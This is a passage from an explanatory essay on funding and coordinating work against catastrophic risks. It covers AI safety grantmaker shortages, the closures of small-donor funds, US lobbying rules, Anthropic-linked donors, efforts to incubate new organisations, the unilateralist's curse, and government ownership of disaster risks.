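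Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting new donors. Three donor organisations founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in an attempt to revive the field. Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications, and it chose 12 projects for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). If only one application in ten deserved the average grant of about $450,000, the consortium would have needed about $23 million, less than 3 per cent of Coefficient Giving's expected AI budget.

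Less information is available on biosecurity. In one recent round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of work on catastrophic risks, recommended about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. These figures do not measure total spending, because governments spend much more than philanthropists on both nuclear and biological dangers. They do show that when donors choose the danger first, plentiful money for one danger does little for the others.

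### How a grant is made

Hazell and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy describe a process with roughly five steps:

1. An applicant sends a proposal, or a grantmaker goes looking for one.
2. The grantmaker investigates whether the plan makes sense and whether this particular team could carry it out. The grantmaker may also suggest a larger budget or another hire, or make the second half of the money depend on results.
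3. The grantmaker writes a recommendation, and a senior colleague or the donor decides. That person usually knows much less about the project, so even an excellent proposal needs someone to argue for it.
4. Staff check the organisation's governance and legal registration, then arrange the payment.
5. The grantmaker follows the work and eventually considers a renewal.

Sometimes nobody has applied to do work that a funder considers urgent. The grantmaker then has to identify the gap, design an organisation to fill it, find a founder and help that person begin. Renewing a grant can be quicker because the grantmaker already knows the team. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* includes an appeal for founders and refers them to a list of projects that its grantmakers want someone to start.

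The table uses invented figures to show why this takes so much more staff time per dollar.

| Kind of grant | Size | Staff time | Money moved per week of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal for a successful organisation | $2 million | 2 weeks | $1 million |
| Proposal from a new applicant | $500,000 | 4 weeks | $125,000 |
| New organisation that the grantmaker designs | $1 million | 20 weeks | $50,000 |

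In a working year of 45 weeks, someone who handled only renewals would move $45 million, and someone who only created organisations would move about $2.3 million. The second person might still do more good, because most of the renewals might have gone through anyway and a new organisation that succeeds can use much more money later. MATS, a research fellowship, for example, received its first $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019, when it was a side project with no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 fellows at a time.

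### Are there too few grantmakers?

Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Moving $1 billion a year would take 10 grantmakers at $100 million each, or 34 at $30 million each. Hazell roughly estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world work full time on AI safety grantmaking, so there may already be enough of them to move $1 billion a year at Muehlhauser's pace.

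The shortage is clearer if each grantmaker moves less money or if there is more money to give. A reader of Hazell's essay put the current average at about $10 million a year per grantmaker, so giving $1 billion a year would take 100 people. If the tens of billions that Muehlhauser expects came to $30 billion over five years, or $6 billion a year, the field would need 60 to 200 grantmakers at his pace and 600 at the slower one. Hazell estimates that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, growing from 45 grantmakers to 200 would take almost six years.

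Muehlhauser also expects most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and creating organisations, which move the least money per hour. If he is right, $30 million a year per person is optimistic unless the new organisations are large from the start.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes helps choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked in a comment on the post why the money had to wait. He named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well, including MATS and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to study such groups, then gives away millions on their advice. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop doing it if it doesn't.

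Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It may want other donors, so that it does not depend on Coefficient Giving.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving requires for each dollar.
- It may have become able to spend more since its last grant, and nobody has had time to look again.
- It may be waiting in the queue for a renewal.

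The last two reasons support Alexander's proposal as much as Muehlhauser's. If known organisations are waiting for someone to read their accounts, temporary staff could clear part of the queue within months. But Alexander's five organisations would take only $50 million, a twentieth of the year's AI budget, if each received $10 million. Quick top-ups could end some needless delays, but most of the money would still not be given out.

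Another reader doubted that grantmakers have too much work. About 1,400 people work on AI safety and there are 50 grantmakers, which makes 28 workers for each grantmaker. If organisations average ten staff, each grantmaker looks after about three of them. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the comparison should use the number of people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. The reader was not persuaded, because almost anyone could count under that definition.

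If each of the field's 1,400 workers costs $200,000 a year, including an office and computing, the whole workforce costs $280 million a year. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for 5,000 people. Donors therefore could not spend $1 billion a year on the existing workforce alone, especially since many of these people work for companies or governments and need no grants. To spend that much, donors would have to fund something expensive, such as large experiments, or somebody would have to build new organisations. This supports Muehlhauser's change of direction, but it also suggests that founders and experienced staff are at least as scarce as grantmakers. He acknowledges the shortage of founders and argues that grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer.

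The case for having grantmakers create organisations depends on whether they are good at it, and there is little public evidence about that. Muehlhauser reports strong success, but Hazell says that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish. The founders of MATS had the idea themselves, so MATS is a better argument for small early grants to unknown applicants. Coefficient Giving has closed an open call for proposals, partly to free staff for creating organisations.

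Coefficient Giving's hiring also makes applicants doubt the shortage. In May 2026 it extended the deadline for these jobs, saying it had received too few applications. A rejected applicant later posted Coefficient Giving's reply, which said that more than 1,500 people had applied. Muehlhauser explained that managers are scarce at his organisation, as elsewhere in the field, and have no time to train people below its standard, so it often hires fewer people in a round than it planned. Hazell adds that a grantmaker's mistakes are damaging and hard for a busy manager to catch. He also thinks Coefficient Giving has probably hired too slowly.

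As with other posts in the field, the case for a high standard in hiring grantmakers depends on how much harm an empty post does. If an empty post leaves $30 million in the bank for a year, the money is still there afterwards, perhaps with interest, and the loss is the harm done by the delay. That favours hiring the runner-up if bad grants would only waste money. If bad grants could speed up a dangerous technology or discredit the field, leaving the post empty may be better.

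### Why two funds for small donors closed

Someone with a few hundred dollars to give cannot hire an adviser. Public funds solve this by pooling small gifts and letting professional grantmakers choose the projects. Two funds that covered catastrophic risks announced in 2026 that they would close.

Longview Philanthropy had run a public fund, the *Emerging Challenges Fund* (ECF), since August 2022. According to its closure notice, more than 2,000 donors contributed and the fund granted over $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In 2025, 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million, or about $690 each (*Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, 2025). That was about 3 per cent of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year. Longview closed the fund because running it well took sustained attention, and because it considers advising major donors its strength.

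A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens at all, but a funder with a small staff and a large budget has good reason to avoid grants that small. The Long-Term Future Fund, which concentrated on small, early projects, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. They totalled just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Spending $1 billion in grants of that size would take more than 23,000 grants.

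In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, says it closed because he and the other managers thought their other work was more useful and because some of the grants he liked best had caused legal difficulties. He also disagrees with Muehlhauser about the shortage. He does not think that hours spent on evaluation are the main obstacle to spending billions well, and thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice important ideas that others overlook and act on them quickly. In his view, full-time grantmakers seldom develop this judgement because they spend so little time doing the work they fund.

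The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and started with about $1 million. It takes applications at any time and typically makes grants below $150,000. But it supports nuclear and biological work only where that work overlaps with AI, so the closures leave fewer public funds that cover several risks.

Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, had relied on the two closing funds since 2023. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it reports that it approached eight possible replacements and found only one available and ready for assessment, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. This does not reflect on the quality of the other seven. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, needs time to build a track record that can be assessed. Some donations that Giving What We Can receives from October 2026 will wait until its next assessments in early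 2027, even if the donors gave promptly.

### Dependence on a few large donors

When one funder supplies much of a field's money, its internal problems affect the whole field. Hazell argues that Coefficient Giving's slow hiring would matter much less if it were one of ten funders of similar size. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it holds a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy and has urged others to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer, which covers AI policy, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

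Organisations connected with effective altruism lost a donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the fraud of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, came to light. His Future Fund had promised money to many of these organisations, and some had made plans that depended on it. The organisations lost the promised grants, and the bankruptcy estate also reclaimed money from earlier ones. A charity that had already spent $1 million of FTX money on salaries could therefore face a demand to repay it.

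MacArthur withdrew more gently. It gave its grantees three years and $30 million to adjust, and it did not ask for old grants back. But advance notice does not replace funding of $20 million a year. Toma argues that large commitments over several years let organisations try new approaches that small, restricted grants do not allow. Such commitments also let an organisation offer someone like Ruth a longer contract, but they can make it more dependent on the donor.

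A newer funding platform, Lightcone Commons, tries to spread decisions among several donors. Its evaluators rank the projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. If several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Moskovitz is among the donors, so the platform reduces dependence on his staff more than on his money. A reader of Parikh's announcement warned that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people who choose them.

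### Lobbying and advocacy

US tax law makes it easier to give money for research than for changing the law. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but the charity may spend only a limited part of its money on lobbying, which means urging legislators or the public to support or oppose particular legislation. Many charities opt for a limit based on their yearly charitable spending. They may spend 20 per cent of the first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore use $250,000 for lobbying, or 12.5 per cent, while one that spends $50 million can use only $1 million, or 2 per cent.

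Private foundations face stricter rules. They pay a penalty tax if they earmark a grant for lobbying, although they may give general support to charities that lobby within legal limits. Section 501(c)(4) non-profits can lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them. A donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar therefore pays $650,000 after tax to give $1 million to a charity, but the full $1 million to give the same amount to a 501(c)(4) group.

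Under these rules, charities can publish analysis of a bill, advise officials on regulations and campaign to change public opinion about a danger without any of it counting as lobbying, as long as they do not call for supporting or opposing particular legislation. But small funders may lack lawyers who can tell them where the limit is. Parikh says that grants close to policy and non-partisan advocacy took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that housed his fund, and that he came to decide which grants to consider with this in mind.

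Critics think the preference for research goes beyond what the law requires. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation does not establish the motive, because many people who worry about AI doubt that a campaign for a pause would help, and a grantmaker who shared that doubt would refuse the money regardless of Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving also funds some work meant to put pressure on companies. Muehlhauser's list of projects that somebody should start includes a public scorecard of AI companies' conduct.

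There is some evidence from funders themselves that advocacy is neglected. Longview Philanthropy counted US policy advocacy among the underfunded priorities that its AI team supported in 2025. Advocacy is also harder than research for a cautious funder to defend, because a failed research project still produces a paper, while a failed campaign may only make enemies. The field has so few large funders that one funder's doubts can keep a campaign from starting, because there may be no other funder willing to support it.

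### Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

The largest new source of money is Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

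Anthropic's employees have pledged large sums too. About half take part in a programme that matches their gifts of shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add about $53 billion.

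Nobody appears to have published a total for what staff have actually given. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Staff at the rival company OpenAI waited about 18 months before it let them donate shares in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Some of the pledged shares may go into donor-advised funds. A gift to one of these charitable accounts is complete for tax purposes, but no project receives anything until the donor recommends a grant. Much of the money may also go to other causes, such as malaria or animal welfare.

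The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge also varies with the company's share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and later traded around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each dollar the price rises or falls changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expected to grant for AI from Good Ventures in all of 2026. The prospect of strict regulation could lower the price. Donors might then have less to give to the organisations that had argued for regulation, even if they did not want to punish those organisations.

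Organisations that examine AI companies risk the most by accepting donations from those companies or their staff, because the public may stop believing their findings. METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found that several other organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, had published no policy on donations from these companies' employees. A public policy would let readers see which donations a group refuses, but it would not remove the bias that comes from social ties. Donors from Anthropic and the people who assess the company often know one another and share a view of the danger, so they may overlook the same mistakes even if no one donates.

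Refusing all money made from AI would leave very few large donors. Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. If the non-profit still holds the shares and uses them for grants, funding for AI safety will continue to depend partly on how well Anthropic does.

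## Who divides the work, and does the field need more central direction?

The organisations that work against catastrophic risks answer to separate boards and donors, and nobody manages them as a whole. In a company, managers set priorities, move staff and close what fails. In this field, not even the largest donor is responsible for making sure that every useful project has somebody working on it. The table lists six tasks that an organised field must get done, and who does most of each in AI safety.

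| Task | Who does most of it | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Large funders, through what they pay for, and writers whose arguments spread on online forums | A few people's judgement carries great weight |
| Dividing the labour | Each organisation for itself, after conversations with friends and at private meetings | Several groups take up one topic while another has nobody |
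| Matching people to projects | Colleagues who recommend one another, with help from job boards and fellowships | Able strangers stay unknown |
| Starting what is missing | Individual founders, grantmakers and incubators, which help people set up new organisations | Few people have the experience |
| Judging results | Funders when a grant comes up for renewal, and the programmes themselves | Programmes have a stake in the answer |
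| Closing what fails | Funders who stop paying, or staff who leave | A weak project can last as long as one donor likes it |

Coefficient Giving is involved in nearly all six, which makes it the closest thing AI safety has to a centre. But it can only offer money, and cannot order an independent research group to switch topics.

### Why networks of acquaintances stop growing

In a field of 50 people, everyone can know everyone else, and a founder who needs an accountant can ask around. The number of possible pairs of people rises from 1,225 in a field that size to almost a million in a field of 1,400. If one person can know 100 colleagues well enough to vouch for them, that is only about 7 per cent of the larger field.

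Raymond Arnold's *Dealing with Network Constraints* (2019) applies this reasoning to careers in effective altruism. New projects seldom have the money or time to search properly for people, so founders start working with those they already know. Much of the work, such as building a website, dealing with taxes or sitting through board meetings, needs only ordinary competence. Arnold thought that many rejected applicants could do it but never heard about the projects. When a project grows into an institution, it creates places that newcomers can find, which lets the network expand. He did not think the network could take in thousands of people at once.

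He advised newcomers to save money, try projects in their spare time and perhaps take an ordinary job in a city where the field is concentrated. That may suit a 25-year-old with few ties, but Ruth, the hospital manager with a mortgage and children, would find it hard to follow. When people are recruited this way, the posts go to those who were free to move.

Arnold later said that management was probably the tightest limit, with mentoring close behind, and that neither could expand quickly because the best people were already busy. One reader disagreed about mentoring, having seen many people mentor well while a scheme paired them with a newcomer, then stop once they left the scheme. If this is common, the shortage of mentors is partly due to a lack of introductions, which take far fewer resources than training.

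In *Optimal level of hierarchy for effective altruism* (2018), Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher from Prague, observed that the movement's organisations had divided their work partly by country and partly by topic. He compared this to an imagined version of Google in which the American office handled search, the German office handled translation, and many other local offices recruited engineers.

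The following year he proposed a hierarchy of small groups. He meant that people should split a large task into parts, and those parts into smaller ones, with somebody looking after each, not that they should form a chain of command. Nobody can stay in touch with 10,000 people, or easily with 200 local groups of 50. But if 20 regional coordinators each deal with ten groups, the centre only has to deal with the 20 coordinators. Another layer would multiply the number of people again without adding to anyone's load.

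Kulveit contrasted this with the movement's usual habit of ranking all the options and picking the best. When several hundred people with similar educations do that, they arrive at the same list and apply for the same research job, while specialised posts stay empty. He suggested several ways to use more of them:

- A research centre could keep the most important questions for its own staff and hand the next ones to outside affiliates.
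- A careers charity could write down how it coaches people and teach the method to local organisers, who already give such advice without it.
- A large funder could let trusted people in local groups give away sums too small for its own staff to assess.

He guessed, without data, that career advice arranged in this way could reach about 100 times as many people as a single organisation that selects the most promising few.

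The middle layer is the weak point, because it needs twenty good regional coordinators, and employers already struggle to find people with that kind of experience. Kulveit doubted that such people were so rare, since many newcomers seemed as able as the people who had built the first organisations. Employers' later reports about supervision are only partial evidence against him, because a local organiser who coaches ten students is also learning to supervise.

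Kulveit also conceded that large structures are hard to steer. He thought the movement would benefit from some of that inertia, because too many people changed career plans whenever someone published a new ranking of causes.

### Attempts to start what is missing

Several groups have deliberately tried to create new organisations. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which ran from April 2020 to May 2021, tried to help people start organisations that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. It spent about $300,000, including grants, and two years of staff time. More than 250 people answered its survey of possible founders, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both starting organisations and working on long-term risks.

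It then tested two methods. In the first, ten fellows spent about 16 hours a week for ten weeks developing their own ideas. The programme produced seven groups, of which five applied for seed money and three received offers. Only one accepted, receiving $53,000 for six months of research into practical measures such as cleaner indoor air and preparation for nuclear war.

In the second, the staff began with 15 promising ideas and looked for founders. This went better at first, and 24 per cent of the 50 people they contacted applied to lead a project. But only one idea reached the stage where an adviser assessed candidates. The others stalled because the adviser lost interest, the idea needed more research, or the staff could not promise continued support. The project's founders had expected well-developed ideas, but the lists they found contained only titles.

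The project closed mainly because two of its three leaders left and the third did not want to run it alone. An1lam, a pseudonymous critic, disputed the project's conclusions about the founder shortage and argued that the programme had not been very entrepreneurial. That objection is reasonable, because a part-time fellowship may put off people who would rather start at once.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made a larger attempt in 2022. Its team of about five spent roughly $721,000 in just under a year. The team hoped to help create very large projects but worked mostly on smaller ones and on research. In 2023 a team there under Ben Snodin turned to incubating projects on AI risk. It listed around 300 ideas, considered 19 seriously, looked for founders for four and was about to launch one, a programme to prepare students for careers in US policy. The work took about two and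 a half person-years. Snodin estimated that five full-time staff could launch roughly two projects a year.

His team then moved away from incubation because money was scarcer and the pool of founders weaker than he had expected. AI projects were also a poor fit for ordinary entrepreneurs, because founders needed deep knowledge of the field and got little feedback on whether they were succeeding. He predicted that funding would improve within one to two years, and it has, but there is still a lack of founders.

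Newer incubators have less of a track record. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* planned a three-month course for early 2024, for up to 20 people with a strong record in research or in building organisations. The pilot ran in London the following winter with eleven organisations. Catalyze Impact later announced that "a number of" them had received initial funding, but did not specify how many. Seldon Labs planned a programme in San Francisco for five to ten AI security companies between January and April 2026. It raises money by selling shares, so it needs start-ups that can make a profit, which few projects in nuclear diplomacy or pandemic planning could do.

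These numbers are too small to give a success rate, and one excellent organisation could justify funding many that fail. But the numbers do show that many people would like to found an organisation and that funders trust few of them to do it.

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field is partly to blame for losing would-be founders, because it gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who build organisations. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he is a founder himself. One commenter added that an employer can usually fill a job with the next-best candidate, but an organisation might not exist without its founder.

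Other commenters doubted that encouraging more founders would help. One argued that founders must judge hard questions without a mentor and often learn too late that they were wrong, so junior people should seldom become founders. Another spent much of 2018 to 2020 recruiting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. He said the clearest effect he could identify was that one person who had seemed uninterested in safety left a job to help OpenAI build more powerful systems. In a loose network, nobody is responsible for counting such cases.

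### Work for people who will never be staff

Even a field ten times larger would employ only a small fraction of the people who worry about these dangers. In 2017 Nick Beckstead, then choosing grants for Open Philanthropy, said that effective altruism had no good way to use large numbers of people. He contrasted it with Teach for America, which trains graduates for a defined role in struggling schools. The nearest equivalent he could think of in effective altruism was earning money to give away.

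Donating is easy to repeat and needs nobody's permission, but it leaves a person's other skills unused. Ruth could also spend two evenings a month as treasurer of a small charity, which would spare its director the work and let a few people in the field see how good she is. Arnold's list of things that new projects lack includes many such tasks. But somebody has to introduce her to the charity, which in the table is a task for colleagues who recommend one another.

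In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared how local chapters of two national associations in the United States, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, worked with volunteers. Some chapters kept many members active, while others in similar places did not. In the weakest chapters, a few experts did almost everything themselves, writing reports and submissions to officials. Other chapters mobilised, meaning they asked as many people as possible to do something small on their own, such as signing a petition. The third approach was organising, in which leaders gave members responsibility for part of the work, had them do it together and coached them until they could lead others. The most active chapters combined mobilising with organising.

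The comparison cannot prove that organising caused the activity, because an active chapter may attract people who are good at coaching. Han's later field experiments with civic associations give some support for a causal effect, since people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the association approached them in a way that built a relationship.

Organising also eases the shortage of supervisors, because leaders train other leaders. If one volunteer leader trains two others each year, and each new leader does the same, there will be three leaders after one year, nine after two and 27 after three. The 10,000 people on a mailing list may send more messages to parliament, but the list does not add leaders from year to year.

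Current campaigns differ in how much they ask of people. ControlAI, a London-based group that wants limits on advanced AI, has staff who brief politicians and a website where visitors can send their representative a prepared message. PauseAI relies more on local volunteer groups, whose organisers arrange protests and meetings with legislators. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons is a coalition of organisations, so individuals take part through its partners. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament has local groups, and its members elect its leadership. Citizens' Climate Lobby trains volunteers to build a lasting relationship with their member of Congress, and the Sunrise Movement, a youth group, lets members start local branches.

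The kinds of roles Han recommends therefore exist for all three dangers, and have existed longest in nuclear and climate campaigns. Nobody appears to have measured how many members move up into them. They also suit some kinds of work better than others, since a trained volunteer can lobby a legislator for years but cannot inspect a missile site or test an AI model before release.

### The argument for a stronger centre

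Without a shared record of who is doing what, people duplicate work by accident. Snodin's team was surprised at least once by how many groups already worked in an area that had looked empty after a fairly thorough search. A commenter on Kidd's post complained instead that the usual advice to founders leads them to start "the 5th evals company" when they should look for problems that everyone else has dropped.

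Duplication is sometimes useful. If ten teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of designing a broad-spectrum vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A central planner who kept one team and closed the rest would cut the chance to 10 per cent.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg used the same arithmetic to show that a harmful action becomes more likely as more groups are able to take it alone. Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a virus more contagious. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of judging otherwise. The method stays secret only if all ten judge correctly, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. So there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one laboratory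 publishes, although none of them is reckless. With 20 laboratories, the chance would be 88 per cent.

A vote would help a great deal. The next table shows the results if each of the ten also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a project that would do good, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
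| Any one of the ten may act | 65% | Almost 100% |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 35% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should rely less on their own judgement, for instance by holding a vote or deferring to the group. But this can go too far. As the last row shows, most good projects are blocked when everyone has a veto.

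Physicists faced a real case of this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results on whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and within days of its April paper two German scientists had written to their government about nuclear explosives. From 1940 a committee of American scientists reviewed such papers before journals printed them, so the author most willing to publish no longer made the decision.

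The unilateralist's curse applies when one actor can do harm that the others cannot undo, for example by publishing a dangerous method or perhaps by running a campaign that turns a government against the whole field. Starting another reading group doesn't carry that risk, and requiring a committee to review every small project would do more harm than good.

### Narrow groups and shared mistakes

The vote in the table works because the ten voters make their mistakes independently. If all ten trust the same essay and make the same mistake, the six-of-ten rule lets a harmful project through 10 per cent of the time, nearly 700 times as often as when their mistakes are independent. Adding 90 more voters who had read the same essay would not lower that rate.

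*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the study of existential risk already has this problem. It says the field's dominant approach combines three uncommon beliefs: that humans should explore becoming something beyond human; that the best world is the one with the greatest total well-being, counting people who would not otherwise exist; and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now.

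The definition of existential risk reflects these beliefs. Bostrom's original definition covers any permanent failure to reach humanity's technological potential. By that standard, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. They also point out that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that a few very rich people fund much of it.

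They have little evidence about what the rest of humanity believes, as they acknowledge when they call for more surveys and public deliberation. The survey they cite of people who favour enhancing humans dates from 2007 and covered members of one association. Their criticism applies much less to arms controllers and epidemiologists, most of whom have never needed a theory of the distant future. But their central point holds even if the majority is wrong, because a narrow group may still fail to notice dangers that a proposed remedy would create for people outside it.

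Cremer and Kemp's argument counts against putting a central council in charge of priorities, because the council would probably recruit from the same places as the field does now. The argument does not favour the present arrangement either, since the field became narrow without anyone deciding that it should. Kulveit pointed out that a few Oxford philosophers will tend to attract more, because people form ties with others like themselves. A body with open appointments and fixed terms could be broader than a network of friends, which has no rule that an outsider can invoke. Cremer and Kemp want the field to use a wider range of methods and to let a wider public judge its proposals.

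Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, object to treating the whole problem as a coordination game, in which a few players with fixed options try to avoid a bad outcome, because this leaves out what groups can do better than any of their members. They ask how a group can combine information scattered among many people. In the experiments they review, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in how well small groups did across many tasks. How members interacted mattered more than their individual ability, and groups did better when everyone spoke for roughly equal amounts of time. Groups with varied knowledge tended to do better than uniform ones, although they also needed a shared goal.

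Most of these experiments involved small groups working on short tasks, so nobody knows how well the findings apply to several hundred organisations. Yang and Sandberg say that research offers no recipe yet. A funder could easily try one proposal they cite, which is to encourage disagreement by rewarding people whose minority forecasts turn out to be right.

These arguments favour centralising some tasks but not others. A public register of projects, including abandoned ones, would reduce accidental duplication without giving anyone power over anyone else. A vote or an outside review makes sense before an irreversible action. Priorities and funding are safer when no single group controls them, because a mistake in either affects all the work that depends on it.

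### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

A field can also have too few institutions. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and its researchers produced much of the early work on existential risk, including the paper on the unilateralist's curse. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. According to the institute's account, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

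In his final report on the institute's history, Sandberg wrote that its fast and flexible way of working had fitted badly with the university's rules and slow decisions. Lack of money was not the cause, since Open Philanthropy had awarded the institute about £13 million in 2018. Some commentators pointed to a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s, but it came to light in January 2023, more than two years after the hiring freeze began. Oxford gave little public explanation, so the faculty's side of the dispute is less well known.

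Whoever was at fault, the institute could not use its donors' money to hire anyone without the faculty's consent. Kulveit had given one of its groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI, as an example of a specialised group growing inside a larger one. The centre left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. When the institute closed in 2024, the centre had its own board, staff and bank account, and it carried on.

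## Who in government is responsible for a catastrophe that has not happened?

Governments can close borders and order hospitals to keep spare ventilators. An independent institute can warn of a pandemic, but it can do neither of these things. Much of the work against catastrophe therefore depends on whether some official has the job of doing it. Risk ownership means assigning a risk to a named official or body with the duty, authority and budget to act on it. Without a budget, an official can do little more than write reports. The duty is needed too, because otherwise the official can spend the money on something else.

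### Why extreme risks often have no owner

Governments divide their work by service, such as health, transport or defence, but a catastrophe would hit all of them at once. In a hypothetical example, a programme to clean the air in public buildings costs 10 million dollars and prevents 30 million in expected losses from a future pandemic. The losses would fall equally on five departments, so each would save 6 million. No department would pay 10 million to save 6 million, although the government as a whole would gain 20 million. Countries free-ride on one another in the same way, but inside a government a prime minister or finance minister can solve the problem by instructing departments to act.

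Ministers also plan for short periods. A catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year has about a 4 per cent chance of happening during a four-year term and a 26 per cent chance over 30 years. A minister who ignores it will usually have left office before anything goes wrong.

Successful prevention is hard to see, but its cost is obvious. In 2009 the French health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine. The outbreak was mild, fewer than one person in ten took the vaccine, and critics accused her of waste. At the time, the state also held about a billion surgical masks. In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for stocking masks for their own staff. By March 2020, when Covid was spreading, the national stock had fallen to about 117 million. The row over the vaccine may not have caused the decline, but few people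 noticed the stock shrinking until they needed masks.

### What voters reward

Politicians would have a stronger reason to prepare for disasters if doing so won them votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether it does, using data on American floods, storms, earthquakes and fires. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning.

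Their data cover nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared the incumbent party's share of the vote with federal spending there over the previous three years. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result, national swings and lasting differences between counties. In effect, they tested whether a county voted differently than it usually did when it received unusually large sums.

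An increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimated what that dollar of preparedness was worth in four steps:

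1. When preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was 1 per cent higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 per cent lower.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million.
3. One per cent of preparedness spending over two cycles was about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.40 of damage in a single cycle.
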